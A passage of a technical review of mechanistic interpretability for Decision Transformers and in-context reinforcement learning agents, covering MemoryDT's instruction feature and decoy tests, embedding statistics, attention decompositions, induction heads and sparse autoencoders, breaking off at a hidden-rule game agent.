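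For the instruction, the group consisted of keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3). Two components explain 85.12% of the variance in these vectors. The first separates keys from balls whatever the square, and Bloom and Bailey call it the instruction feature. (They say that this component alone explains 60%, but give that figure for six vectors, although they list eight.)

Two components explain 85.12% of the variance in the eight vectors. They would explain 29% if the variance were spread evenly, since eight vectors can vary in at most seven directions once the mean is removed. They would explain 50% if the vectors formed four exactly opposite pairs, with the pairs equal in length and at right angles to one another. The result therefore requires more than opposition between keys and balls on each square, and the pairs for different squares must also partly line up.

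The second component is less clear. It distinguishes between instructions seen from the start and those seen when looking back, but the sign reverses between keys and balls. Items at (4,3) should also score highly on it but barely do. Bloom and Bailey suspect that PCA causes these problems, because it can only return orthogonal directions and the model's features need not be orthogonal.

The results for the target items were tidier, with two components explaining 83.69% of the variance. The first corresponds to the arrangement of the targets as seen from the start, and the second to the arrangement as seen from the end of the corridor. Keys and balls again lie in nearly opposite directions. The two views of the targets have almost separate directions, whereas the instruction has one direction for several views. There was only a faint sign of a general target feature, which the authors think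 longer training might have produced.

To see how widely a direction is used, Bloom and Bailey took its dot product with every key and ball item and drew the results on the seven-by-seven grid:

$$\mathrm{map}_c(i,j) = u^\top f_{i,j,c}$$

Bloom and Bailey call this picture a feature map. For the instruction feature, it shows values of similar size and opposite sign for keys and balls on many squares where the instruction might appear, including squares outside the original group. The squares outside the group are useful evidence because the result inside it is partly circular. Bloom and Bailey chose items whose keys resembled one another and whose balls pointed the other way, so the first component was almost bound to separate keys from balls.

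### Decoy objects

A direction can separate keys from balls without affecting the model's behaviour. Bloom and Bailey tested the instruction feature by predicting how to deceive the model. If the first frame has a key as its instruction, adding balls on other squares where the model has learned to recognise an instruction should cancel the key and then outweigh it. The real key stays in view. Since the token is a sum, its value along $u$ becomes

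$$u^\top O' = u^\top O + u^\top f_{0,5,ball} + u^\top f_{4,2,ball}$$

If every key adds 1 and every ball subtracts 1, the original frame has a value of 1. One decoy lowers it to 0 and two lower it to −1, which is also the value of a frame whose only instruction is a ball.

The test used the usual walk of four steps to the wall, in all four versions of the task and at requested returns of 0 and 0.892. In each of the eight cases, Bloom and Bailey kept the later observations unchanged and compared five versions of the first frame: the original, one with the instruction actually flipped, one with a decoy at (0,5), one with a decoy at (4,2), and one with both decoys. (One list in the post puts the second decoy at (2,4), but the results and the cluster of instruction items both indicate (4,2).) To make each decoy, they added the vector for the object but not one for its colour, so the decoys were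 colourless objects, which the environment can't produce.

Bloom and Bailey measured the restored logit difference on a scale where 0 is the original frame and 1 is the effect of flipping the real instruction. Two decoys together mostly restored between 0.80 and 0.90, and at most 0.92. They fell short of 1 because they moved the value along $u$ less far than a real flip did, which Bloom and Bailey found by calculating that value for every frame.

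In about half the cases, a single decoy had roughly half the effect, as it would if the effects added up. In others it did almost nothing. For example, when the instruction was a ball, with a ball on the left, a key on the right and a return of 0, a decoy key at (0,5) achieved 0.43, while one at (4,2) achieved only 0.03.

This looks awkward for the idea of a single feature, but a steep response could produce it. Suppose that the restored effect depends on the remaining strength $x$ of the original instruction as $1/(1+e^{6x})$, and that the decoys differ in strength, at 0.95 and 0.42:

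| Invented example | Remaining strength $x$ | Restored logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 0.00 |
| Decoy at (4,2) | 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Decoy at (0,5) | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Both decoys | 1 − 0.42 − 0.95 = −0.37 | 0.90 |
| Instruction flipped | −1 | 1.00 |

In this explanation, one feature accounts for all the results, although the two single effects add up to barely half of the joint effect. The feature map contains the decoys' actual strengths, so anyone with the model could check whether they differ enough. The explanation also implies that a difference in strength between two decoys should favour the same decoy at both requested returns, because the observation token is the same at both. If the order changed with the return, something other than this feature would have to be involved.

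Bloom and Bailey repeated the decoy test on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant of the model trained on the same data. Two decoys worked better there, and in some cases had a larger effect than flipping the real instruction. The key at (0,5) was again stronger than the one at (4,2). Since each model learned its own item vectors, the weakness probably comes from the task and the data rather than an accident of one training run. However, both models use the same item code, and Bloom and Bailey say the transfer isn't surprising.

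The post reports no decoys on squares where, according to the feature map, a ball should have little or no effect on the instruction feature. Without this important control, it's hard to tell how much of the result depends on choosing the right squares and how much on the presence of any extra ball.

The decoys work because the model adds up the evidence from all squares without checking for contradictions. This shortcut is harmless in training because an episode never shows two instructions in one frame. Bloom and Bailey note that a model robust to their decoys would need more complicated circuits, which would be harder to interpret. They take this as weak evidence against the claim that more interpretable networks are also more robust.

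### Editing the direction itself

Adding an item vector changes the token in many directions at once. To isolate the instruction feature, Bloom and Bailey also changed the first observation along $u$ alone:

$$O' = O + \alpha u$$

They varied $\alpha$ and plotted the score for left minus the score for right against the resulting value along $u$. The curves looked very similar to those from the decoys, and were somewhat clearer. Some were almost straight, while others were S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The authors think different curves may mean different mechanisms.

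The experiment shows that the direction is causal. Moving the first observation along it is enough to change the turn several steps later, with no new object in view. Bloom and Bailey go further and say that the feature "entirely explains" the effect of the decoys. Similar curves support this, but the post gives no measure of how closely they agree, and a decoy could still have some effect through other directions. A direct test would remove the instruction feature from a decoy's vector $d$ and add only the rest:

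$$d_{\perp} = d - (u^\top d)\, u$$

If the feature explained everything, adding $d_\perp$ would leave the turn unchanged.

The intervention also failed to reverse the action in one configuration: a key on the left, a ball on the right and a requested return of 0.892. Flipping the real instruction doesn't reverse the action there either. Bloom and Bailey conclude that the model doesn't quite implement the exclusive-or rule and leave the explanation to later work.

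MemoryDT's look-back occurs in this configuration and may explain the failure. A right turn leads to the ball, but when the instruction is a key, it also starts the move back to check the instruction. The patching figures from May, which probably come from this configuration, show that the scores still depend heavily on the instruction. If so, the failure lies in how the model uses the instruction, and the feature itself could be working normally.

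### A direction without a circuit

The decoys and the direct edits show that a direction in MemoryDT's input causally affects its action scores. They don't identify the heads and MLPs that use this direction, because the experiments changed the token and measured the action scores without examining the network in between. Some head must carry the instruction from the first observation to the decision position, and the shape of the curves must come from non-linear parts of the network.

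Knowing the direction $u$ would make the circuit easier to find. The path-patching test for the instruction sends the whole difference between a key and a ball, $w_{key} - w_{ball}$, through a head in the first layer, and that difference may include directions the model never uses. Sending only $u$ would make the result easier to interpret, and comparing results across the eight heads would show which could carry the feature.

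The model may also be more sensitive to a direction other than the one PCA found, because PCA finds the direction in which the item vectors vary most, without using the action scores. The gradient of the left/right difference with respect to the first observation would give the direction of greatest effect, at least for small changes. If $u$ and this gradient pointed roughly the same way in all eight cases, the evidence for a single instruction feature would be much stronger. Bloom and Bailey list this kind of comparison among their open questions.

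The method depended on prior knowledge of the task. Bloom and Bailey knew which squares could show an instruction and selected the items accordingly. They expect the clustering to fail on a language model, where the largest feature in each vector would alone determine its neighbours, and suggest probes or sparse autoencoders instead. The method also can't be applied directly to a trajectory model that embeds states with a convolutional network, because such a model has no list of item vectors to cluster.

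### Statistics of embeddings in the Elastic Decision Transformer

Another approach is to summarise the embeddings as a whole and test whether the summary is related to performance. Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025) did this in *Toward Explainable Offline RL* for the Elastic Decision Transformer, a variant that adjusts how much history it uses at each decision so that it can join good parts of different episodes.

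They compared the ordinary model with two versions that have an extra training loss. The loss comes from random network distillation, in which one network, the predictor, learns to match the output of another network with fixed random weights:

$$L_{int} = \| f_{pred}(x) - f_{target}(x) \|^2$$

The prediction error is usually large for unfamiliar inputs, so researchers use it as a curiosity reward for agents that explore. Here the data is fixed and the agent can't explore, so the loss can only change what the network learns. In EDT-SIL, $x$ is the state embedding, and in EDT-TIL it is the transformer's output.

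The models controlled four simulated robots, with five training runs for each combination. For the analysis, Guiducci and colleagues took the best model of each kind, ran it for one episode of up to 1,000 steps and saved the state embeddings, repeating the process three times. They then computed the trace of the covariance matrix (the total variance across all dimensions), the average length of an embedding, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings.

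Two of these numbers are nearly the same measurement. For embeddings $e$ with covariance matrix $C$ and mean $\bar e$,

$$\text{average of } \|e\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(C) + \|\bar e\|^2$$

so when the mean is small, the trace is close to the squared length. For the ordinary model on the four-legged robot Ant, the average length is 24.92, whose square is 621.0, and the trace is 620.76.

EDT-SIL made the embeddings more compact, with a lower trace than the ordinary model's in seven of eight comparisons across two sets of training data. The paper also says that EDT-TIL promotes orthogonality, meaning lower cosine similarity, but in its reported figures the similarity fell in only four of the eight comparisons.

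The link to performance is much weaker than it looks. For each robot, the paper reports the measure that correlates most strongly with the score, with correlations as strong as −0.950. But each correlation is calculated from three points, the averages for the three kinds of model. With three points and normally distributed data, chance gives a correlation of at least 0.95 in size about one time in five, and choosing the strongest of three measures makes such a result more likely. For Ant, the published averages give a correlation of +0.98 for cosine similarity, stronger than the −0.907 that the paper lists as the strongest.

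The appendix contains the same averages for models trained on the medium-replay data, which adds noisier episodes from early in training. They provide a rough check on whether the correlations hold up:

| Robot | Measure named in the paper | Correlation, medium data | Correlation, medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Covariance trace | −0.91 | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Covariance trace | +0.85 | +0.25 |
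| Hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.66 | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The correlation for Ant changes sign and the one for HalfCheetah nearly disappears, while those for Hopper and Walker2d persist. Walker2d also has the largest performance gain on the medium data, from 68.50 for the ordinary model to 73.50 for EDT-TIL. On Ant, the gain from 88.84 to 90.49 is smaller than the spread between training runs.

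Guiducci and colleagues also report that the embeddings of the three kinds of model differ significantly, with *p*-values of 0.011 or less in the results they list. Repeated episodes from one trained network of each kind can show that those three networks differ, but attributing the difference to the extra loss would require comparing embeddings from several training runs of each kind.

Even with more runs, these measures could not identify a mechanism. Rotating every embedding in the same way leaves all three unchanged, so they can't pick out a direction with a particular meaning, such as the instruction feature in MemoryDT, which Bloom and Bailey could test by moving along it. Shuffling the embeddings among the states also leaves the measures unchanged, even though it would destroy all the information about what the robot is doing.

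The paper nevertheless claims a "mechanistic basis" for the improvements. The abstract of a retitled version, *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, says that the extra loss shapes the geometry in ways that "facilitate better decision-making". The latest version, *Unpacking the Role of Intrinsic Motivation in Elastic Decision Transformers* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2026), again describes a statistical analysis after training.

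Causation could even run in the opposite direction. Each model produced its own episode, and a robot that walks well passes through different states from one that stumbles. Two models with identical state embeddings could therefore differ in all three measures only because they behave differently. Feeding the same recorded states to every model would remove this confound. One could then rescale or shift the embeddings in a running model to see whether the robot's score changes.

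## 2022 to 2025: attention across token types and timesteps

Some attention head must carry the instruction from MemoryDT's first observation to the decision position. The tokens a head attends to differ in type and timestep. A map of attention weights shows which tokens receive the most attention, but not whether they receive it because of their content or their timestep. In the first layer, these two effects can be separated algebraically in the attention score.

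### Content and time in one score

Every token that enters the first layer is the sum of a content vector $c$, which comes from the return, state or action, and a timestep embedding $e$. Suppose that token $i$ at step $t$ is gathering information (the query) and token $j$ at step $u$ is a possible source (the key). Leaving out LayerNorm, the score has four terms:

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big( c_i^\top W_{QK}\, c_j + c_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_u + e_t^\top W_{QK}\, c_j + e_t^\top W_{QK}\, e_u \Big)$$

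With the query named first, these are the content–content, content–time, time–content and time–time terms. In an invented example, a head at the decision position of step 9 can attend to the six tokens of steps 5 and 8, and the states at those two steps look the same:

| Key | Content–content | Content–time | Time–content | Time–time | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, step 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.22 |
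| State, step 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Action, step 5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Return, step 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| State, step 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Action, step 8 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.01 |

The three tokens of step 5 share one timestep embedding, so they have the same content–time term and the same time–time term. Together these terms add 2 to each score, which gives every token of step 5 about 7.4 times as much attention as the token of the same type at step 8. They can't make the state receive more attention than the return of the same step. That difference, a factor of 2.7 at both steps, comes entirely from the two terms that contain the key's content. Each embedding map has its own bias, which can act as a type label.

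The example also shows that a head can use timestep as a proxy for content. The head attends mostly to the state at step 5, although the state at step 8 looks identical. If the agent always passes a signpost at step 5 in the training data, this head will retrieve the signpost every time without being able to recognise one. Its attention map would look the same as that of a head that does recognise signposts, unless the timing changed, for instance because the agent wasted a step and passed the signpost at step 6.

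A researcher can test for this confound without waiting for such an episode by swapping the two steps' timestep embeddings in the head's keys, for all three tokens of each step, while keeping the contents fixed. If the head in the example responded to the timestep, the 0.59 would move to the state at step 8. If it responded to content, it would keep attending to the same observation.

Attention scores in deeper layers have more terms because earlier heads and MLPs have added their outputs to each token. In MemoryDT's second layer, a token is the sum of its content, its timestep embedding, eight head outputs and one MLP output. The query and key each have these eleven parts, so the score has 121 terms.

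### MemoryDT's shifting attention

Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* shows the attention pattern of one first-layer head. At a requested return of 0.90, state and action tokens attend to state token 5, the starting observation, but not to the return tokens. Action tokens also seem to attend to earlier actions. Bloom suspected that this could be a form of memorisation, or that it had helped the model identify during training which agent it was imitating.

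The timestep confound is likely here. The starting observation always shows the instruction, so the head could attend to that observation because of its timestep or because of the key or ball it contains. Computing the four terms from the head's weights and a few recorded tokens would distinguish these explanations, but Bloom didn't publish such a breakdown.

At a return of 0, the later return and action tokens attended to return token 7. Bloom called the change dramatic and said he had theories about it, without giving them. The expansion narrows the possibilities. All nine return tokens contain the same number and therefore have the same content vector. For an action token $a$ as the query, the scores of return tokens 7 and 6 differ by

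$$\mathrm{score}(R_7) - \mathrm{score}(R_6) = \frac{x_a^\top W_{QK}\,(e_7 - e_6)}{\sqrt d}$$

where $e_7$ and $e_6$ are the timestep embeddings of those two tokens. The requested return doesn't appear in this expression. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the action tokens must already have preferred return token 7 to return token 6 at 0.90, and changing the request can only raise or lower all nine return tokens together. At 0.90 the return's content probably kept their scores so low that the preference was invisible. At 0 the learned return vector drops out, and the preference appears on the map.

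MemoryDT keeps LayerNorm, which rescales each token and so can change the size of the preference. The argument also doesn't apply when return tokens are the queries, because their content changes with the requested return.

### What an attention map leaves out

Researchers have presented attention maps as explanations of trajectory models since the first paper. Chen and colleagues trained a variant that also predicts returns, using a task in which an agent must fetch a key and later reach a door. In a successful episode, attention peaked near the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door, which they took as a sign that the model associates states with rewards. *StARformer* (2021) shows that attention from actions to screen patches in the game Breakout falls mostly on the ball, the paddle and the bricks. The paper treats this as validation that the model captures essential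 spatial relations. Neither analysis includes an intervention on the attention heads.

An attention weight is only one factor in a head's direct effect, since the output-value circuit determines what each attended token adds to the action scores. A weight of 0.90 on a token with an effect of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.02 on a token with an effect of 50 contributes 1. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head must attend to some token even when it adds nothing to the action scores.

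*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) studies a small transformer trained on relations between pairs of items. It measures how much more each second-layer head attends to the correct earlier token than to the incorrect ones, then ablates heads singly and in groups. One head scored low on this measure but carried essential information, so anyone choosing heads from the attention map would have missed it.

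Attention maps have supported nearly opposite diagnoses of Decision Transformers. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied a model controlling the four-legged robot Ant, whose achieved returns differed greatly from the requested ones. They averaged the first layer's attention from the current state over an episode and found that most of it went to states and little to returns. They concluded that the return nearly vanishes as it passes through the network. To fix this, they added an attention step that can read only returns, and they rescaled each state and action by the return from the same timestep. These changes cut the gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

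Wang and colleagues infer from attention maps that their decoupled model scores higher because it does not attend to returns. Tanaka and colleagues want the agent to match the requested return, while Wang and colleagues want a high score, so both designs may work. Neither result shows that the amount of attention on returns caused the original problem.

MemoryDT gives a reason to doubt the claim by Tanaka and colleagues. State tokens in its first-layer head do not attend to the returns either, yet changing the return reverses the turn at the wall, so another head or a later layer must carry the return information. A more direct test would leave the trained model unchanged and add a constant to every return token's attention score. Adding $\ln 5$, for example, multiplies each return token's attention weight by five relative to the other tokens. If the robot then followed the requested return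 more closely, too little attention to returns would be a plausible cause of its earlier deviation.

### One token for each part of an action

Some games require several choices at once, such as moving forward while shooting. A standard Decision Transformer puts the whole combination into one action token, so an attention map can't show which part of it matters. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) gives each part its own token. The paper tests this design, called M-SAT, on two tasks in the first-person shooter environment ViZDoom. In Deadly Corridor, the agent walks past attacking monsters to a green vest. Each action has four parts (turning, moving forward or back, stepping sideways, and attacking), so each step has six tokens, including the return and the state. My Way Home is a maze with two-part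 actions, so each step has four tokens.

In M-SAT, a small network forms each action token by combining the chosen part of the action with the embedding of the state in which the agent chose it. The timestep embedding is again the same throughout the step, so the four action tokens of one step in Deadly Corridor share their time and state. If a head treats the attack token differently from the other three, the difference must depend on the action part, possibly in combination with the state.

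In one recorded episode, several heads linked state 21, where the agent fired at an enemy, to many later tokens. These included the attack tokens at steps 31 and 32, shortly before the agent fired again. Moodley and colleagues conclude that state 21 directly influences the attack action.

The order of computation rules out the simplest version of this claim. The model chooses all four parts of an action at the state token, before the four action tokens enter the sequence. Attention from the attack token of step 31 to state 21 therefore can't have influenced the decision to attack at step 31, although it could influence later ones. Explaining the decision at step 31 would require examining what state token 31 attends to.

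Other maps show similar patterns. In My Way Home, one head's attention seems to pass from state 3 to state 21 and then to state 41 along the route to the goal, and heads in layer 6 link the actions the agent takes to turn a corner. Moodley and colleagues displayed the attention scores but didn't ablate or patch any head.

They retrained whole models with parts of the design removed. Without the state embedding in the action tokens, the average reward fell from 14.88 to 12.28 in Deadly Corridor and from 0.964 to 0.747 in My Way Home. When they doubled the context in My Way Home to 60 steps, the version without it did slightly better, at 0.960 against 0.928. The extra state information may mainly compensate for a short context.

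Moodley and colleagues also compared models with and without the position code that ties tokens to a timestep. They reasoned that a model with this code has to learn to recognise the same view separately at different times. Removing the code raised the reward in Deadly Corridor from 14.88 to 16.17, but lowered it in My Way Home from 0.964 to 0.863, with a wide spread between runs. With the longer context, the difference in My Way Home disappeared.

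The improvement in Deadly Corridor would fit a timestep confound. The monsters stand at fixed places, so the step number roughly predicts what comes next in the expert's recordings, but it misleads an agent that falls behind the expert's pace. The reward alone can't confirm this explanation. A causal transformer can also recover some information about order from the mask, so removing the code doesn't remove all information about time.

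### Finding a match and copying what followed

The best-known attention circuit in language models is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as completing a sequence A, B, …, A with B. The paper argues that such heads may explain most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt, but calls its evidence for large models preliminary and indirect. The evidence is stronger for small attention-only models, where, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ablating the heads damages this ability.

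The circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C A B, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the first B. At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to the position of C because it contains this information, and raises the score for C. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this link K-composition, because the first head's output becomes part of the second head's keys.

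In a Decision Transformer, the useful match is usually between states: the agent has seen this view before and turned left. The action token comes directly after its state, so the first head still has to move information by one position. Other matches need other distances. If the second head is to find an earlier action $a_u$ at step $u$, the first must bring the matching item to it from further back:

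| Match on | Item that must reach $a_u$ | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | $s_u$ | 1 |
| The requested return | $R_u$ | 2 |
| The previous action | $a_{u-1}$ | 3 |
| The previous state | $s_{u-1}$ | 4 |

The timestep embedding makes some of these lookups easier. To attend to the state from its own step, the head at $a_u$ needs a large time–time term for equal timesteps and a content term that favours states. To attend to the previous step, it needs a large time–time term for every pair of neighbouring steps. Because each step number has a separately learned embedding, a model might match previous actions well at common step numbers and badly at rare ones.

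Copying also changes. A language model copies a word from its input vocabulary to its output vocabulary, but an induction head in a Decision Transformer has to turn an action embedding into an action score. With $E_a$ for the matrix of action embeddings and $W_A$ for the action head, the direct effect of attending to each action is

$$W_A\, W_{OV}\, E_a$$

For MemoryDT's seven usable actions, a seven-by-seven table can show how attending to each action changes the score of every action. In a copying head, attending to an action should raise that action's score more than any other. Nobody seems to have published this table, or a complete induction circuit, for a return-conditioned Decision Transformer.

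The closest results come from transformers trained on synthetic sequences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a circuit that estimates how often each state followed the current one in the context, effectively an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. The circuit depends on the first MLP as well as the two attention layers, so an attention map would have shown only part of it. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) uses interleaved chains, where a token's relevant predecessor may not be the token immediately before it. Three-layer attention-only transformers learned to select the right dependency from the context. A trajectory model could have to choose among the distances in the table in a similar way.

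### Induction heads built into an agent

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trains a causal transformer on the complete learning histories of other agents, from their early failures to their later successes. Because these histories include failures, copying an earlier action is useful only if that action worked. The trained transformer can improve at a new task as its own history grows, without changing its weights, an ability called in-context reinforcement learning.

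Models in this field often pack a whole transition into one token, which shortens the long histories. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, combine the previous action, the previous reward and the current state. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, combine a state, the action taken there, the next state and the reward. The layout determines how far a head must look from a matching state to learn what happened next:

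| Layout | Action taken | Reward or next return | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, state, action | 1 token later | 2 later | 3 later |
| Return, state, four action parts | 1 to 4 later | 5 later | 6 later |
| (Previous action, previous reward, state) | 1 later | 1 later | 1 later |
| (State, action, next state, reward) | same token | same token | same token |

In the last layout, a model can match a state and retrieve its outcome without a previous-token head, but an attention map no longer shows whether a head used the state, the action or the reward.

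Zisman and colleagues built induction heads into their model rather than searching for them in a trained one. Their n-gram layer finds earlier places where the last $n$ items of the history also occurred, and attends only to what followed. The layer finds matches with a fixed comparison, while the network learns how to use the retrieved vectors. For camera images, a separately trained encoder reduces each image to a four-by-four grid of codes, and two images match only if all sixteen codes are the same.

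Researchers added an n-gram layer to a transformer with 20 million parameters and compared it with plain Algorithm Distillation on tasks with hidden goals. In a nine-by-nine grid, the model with the n-gram layer needed just over 20 random hyperparameter settings to find its best configuration, while plain Algorithm Distillation needed more than 400. In a version with a hidden key and door, the n-gram model came close to the best possible score on new goals after training on 100 goals, while plain Algorithm Distillation levelled off well below that.

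The headline claim of 27 times less data is weaker than these direct comparisons. The figure is the estimated 204.8 million transitions in the original Algorithm Distillation dataset divided by the 7.5 million that Zisman and colleagues used. The original researchers had not tried to find the smallest sufficient dataset.

As a control, Zisman and colleagues shuffled the n-gram attention matrix in a 3D version of the hidden-goal task so that the layer retrieved the wrong moments. The expected best score was then 0.51, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary model. With correct matches, scores in the same task ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, so the benefit depends on retrieving the right moments and doesn't come from the additional parameters alone. Matching two or three items had no clear advantage over matching one. One-item matching scored 0.74 in one search and 0.69 in another, apparently with the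 same settings, and that difference is about as large as the differences between match lengths.

These experiments show that matching and copying helps an agent when someone supplies the circuit, but not whether ordinary training produces the same circuit. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) looked for reward-related heads in the language model Qwen3-32B, which wrote repeated drafts of a text and received a score of 1 or 10 for each. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29.1%), attention to a draft correlated significantly with its score, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Time could again be a confound, because later drafts may tend to be both better and closer to the current position. Ablating these heads, or swapping the scores while leaving the drafts in place, would test whether the heads respond to reward.

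### Answers stored in the history

Fang and Rajan carried out the most detailed interventions on attention in this field. Their transformer has three layers with four heads each. It has no positional embeddings, which removes the timestep confound. The input is a record of random exploration, followed by a query token that contains only the agent's current state. The model learns to output the best action for that state. Every new environment represents its states with new random ten-number vectors, so the model has to learn from the record which states are connected.

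One model learned to find a hidden reward in a five-by-five grid. In new grids, it reached nearly the maximum score after seeing the reward once. In more than 60% of tests it took a shortcut that didn't appear in the record, compared with 2% by chance. Fang and Rajan masked the query token's attention to all transitions that involved a particular state, one layer at a time. Masking in layers 1 and 3 had little effect on performance. In layer 2, performance fell when they masked transitions near the agent or the goal, but not when they masked those in between.

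Linear decoders could read the agent's position and the direction of the goal from the query token by layer 2. Fang and Rajan suggest that the model arranges the states on a map, calculates the angle to the goal and moves that way. The masking results support the part of this explanation that concerns the two endpoints. The decoders show that the angle is present but don't establish that the model uses it.

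The other model learned tree-shaped mazes. In the 127-state test maze, the best action is to go back towards the root in all but six states, which lie on the path from the root to the reward. When Fang and Rajan forced the last layer's query token to attend only to transitions involving the current state, the model still chose correctly on the path to the reward.

A further test counts against the explanation that an induction head retrieves what the agent did last time, although this is what it would look like on an attention map. The choice remained correct when the query token could use only transitions that led away from the reward along the path. The recorded action in those transitions goes back towards the root, so copying it would have been a mistake. Transitions off the path did impair the choice.

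Decoders suggest that the model instead uses two facts that transition tokens contain by the last layer but the original record does not: whether the transition lies on the path to the reward, and which action would reverse it. Earlier layers seem to compute these by passing information between neighbouring transitions, starting near the reward. The query token then only has to find a marked transition at its own location.

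Fang and Rajan conclude that neither model uses standard planning, because the query token doesn't need the states between the agent and the goal. That holds for the computation at the query token, but in the tree mazes they describe the model joining transitions into a path within the record, which is arguably planning done before the query arrives. Masking attention between the transition tokens would test how much the final choice depends on that earlier step. Another test would be to reverse only the path marker inside a single token. If the agent then turned back towards the root, that would show that the marker is a cause of the choice and not just decodable.

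## 2024 to 2026: sparse dictionaries trained on decision positions

Bloom and Bailey found MemoryDT's instruction feature with principal component analysis, but only after choosing by hand the items that could show an instruction. For models where no one can list such items, they suggested sparse autoencoders, which need only a large collection of activations. The DT-Circuits toolkit includes a module for sparse autoencoders. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on a puzzle-solving agent, a model of the board game Othello and several large robot policies, but none of these models takes a return-to-go as input.

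In a sequence of states, actions and feedback, the positions hold different kinds of data, their vectors can differ greatly in size, and researchers cannot work out what a latent stands for by reading passages of text.

### Which positions, and how many dictionaries

A dictionary can describe only what is in the vectors it was trained on. In a Decision Transformer, the obvious place to collect them is the decision position, because the action head uses nothing else. In MemoryDT, a dictionary trained there could show that information about the instruction is present when the agent is at the wall. To show how a return token represents the requested return before an attention head moves that information, a dictionary would need vectors from the return tokens, in a layer before the last.

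When one token type outnumbers the others, a dictionary trained on all positions can use up its latents on that type. In a robot policy, most tokens are patches of a camera image. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary on all the positions of a layer and gives it four times as many latents as the layer is wide, so that some remain for the words of the instruction and for the action positions.

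Averaging the tokens of a timestep into one vector takes less compute. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) do this with image tokens. Averaging weakens anything that appears on only a few tokens. If a direction has a strength of 10 on one of 200 tokens and 0 on the rest, its strength in the average is 0.05. Averaging also discards each token's position, which in a robot policy helps to show whether a latent concerns the scene or the coming action.

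Some policies have two networks of different widths, so they need at least two dictionaries. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, train separate dictionaries for the current image, the predicted future and the action. All tokens in a Decision Transformer have the same width, so they could share one dictionary. Separate dictionaries for returns, states and actions would lose little, however, because a head's output-value matrix usually changes the direction of what the head moves. Even in a shared dictionary, the return would therefore usually need one latent at its own token and another at the decision position.

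### Why large vectors win

The case for separate dictionaries, or at least separate scaling, is stronger when token types differ in size. Suppose that state vectors have a length of 20 and return vectors a length of 2, and that each type has its own latent pointing in exactly the right direction. For a vector of length $a$, an activation of $z$ costs

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty that keeps latents inactive. The cheapest activation is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 4$:

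| Invented example | Length | Activation of its latent | Squared error | Share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State token | 20 | 18 | 4 | 1% |
| Return token | 2 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The total error is 8 out of a total squared length of 404, so the autoencoder appears to reproduce 98% of its input even though its return latent never fires. Removing the penalty would not remove the bias. If the autoencoder had room for one more latent, using it to reduce the error on states by 2% of their squared length would lower the loss by 8, while using it to reproduce the return perfectly would lower the loss by only 4.

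The return vector's short length may not limit its effect within the transformer itself. In models like MemoryDT, LayerNorm rescales each token before the attention heads use it, so a vector of length 2 can influence the action as much as one of length 20.

Dividing every vector by the same constant leaves the ratio at ten to one. A better approach is to scale each token type $\tau$ by its own statistics:

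$$\tilde x = \frac{x - \mu_\tau}{\sigma_\tau}$$

Here $\mu_\tau$ is the average vector for that type and $\sigma_\tau$ is the typical distance from it. The drawback is that noise in a nearly constant token type grows along with the signal.

Subtracting the average vector also matters. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that an offset common to all vectors made up 88 to 95% of their length, and no penalty setting gave the sparsity they wanted until they removed this offset. For the OpenVLA policy, they also left out two image tokens whose vectors were far longer than the others.

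Subtracting the mean makes above-average and below-average returns point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a linear return embedding would then need two latents, one for each direction. A researcher who found a latent for "low return" might have found only half of a single scale.

### An agent that has to guess the rule

The clearest test so far of a dictionary on a mixed sequence uses the Game of Hidden Rules. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) studies an agent that has to move nine coloured shapes from a board into four buckets. At each step the agent picks a shape and a bucket, and a hidden rule determines whether the move is accepted. An accepted shape leaves the board, and the agent should clear the board with as few rejections as possible.

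Every episode uses one of two rules, and the agent never learns which:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

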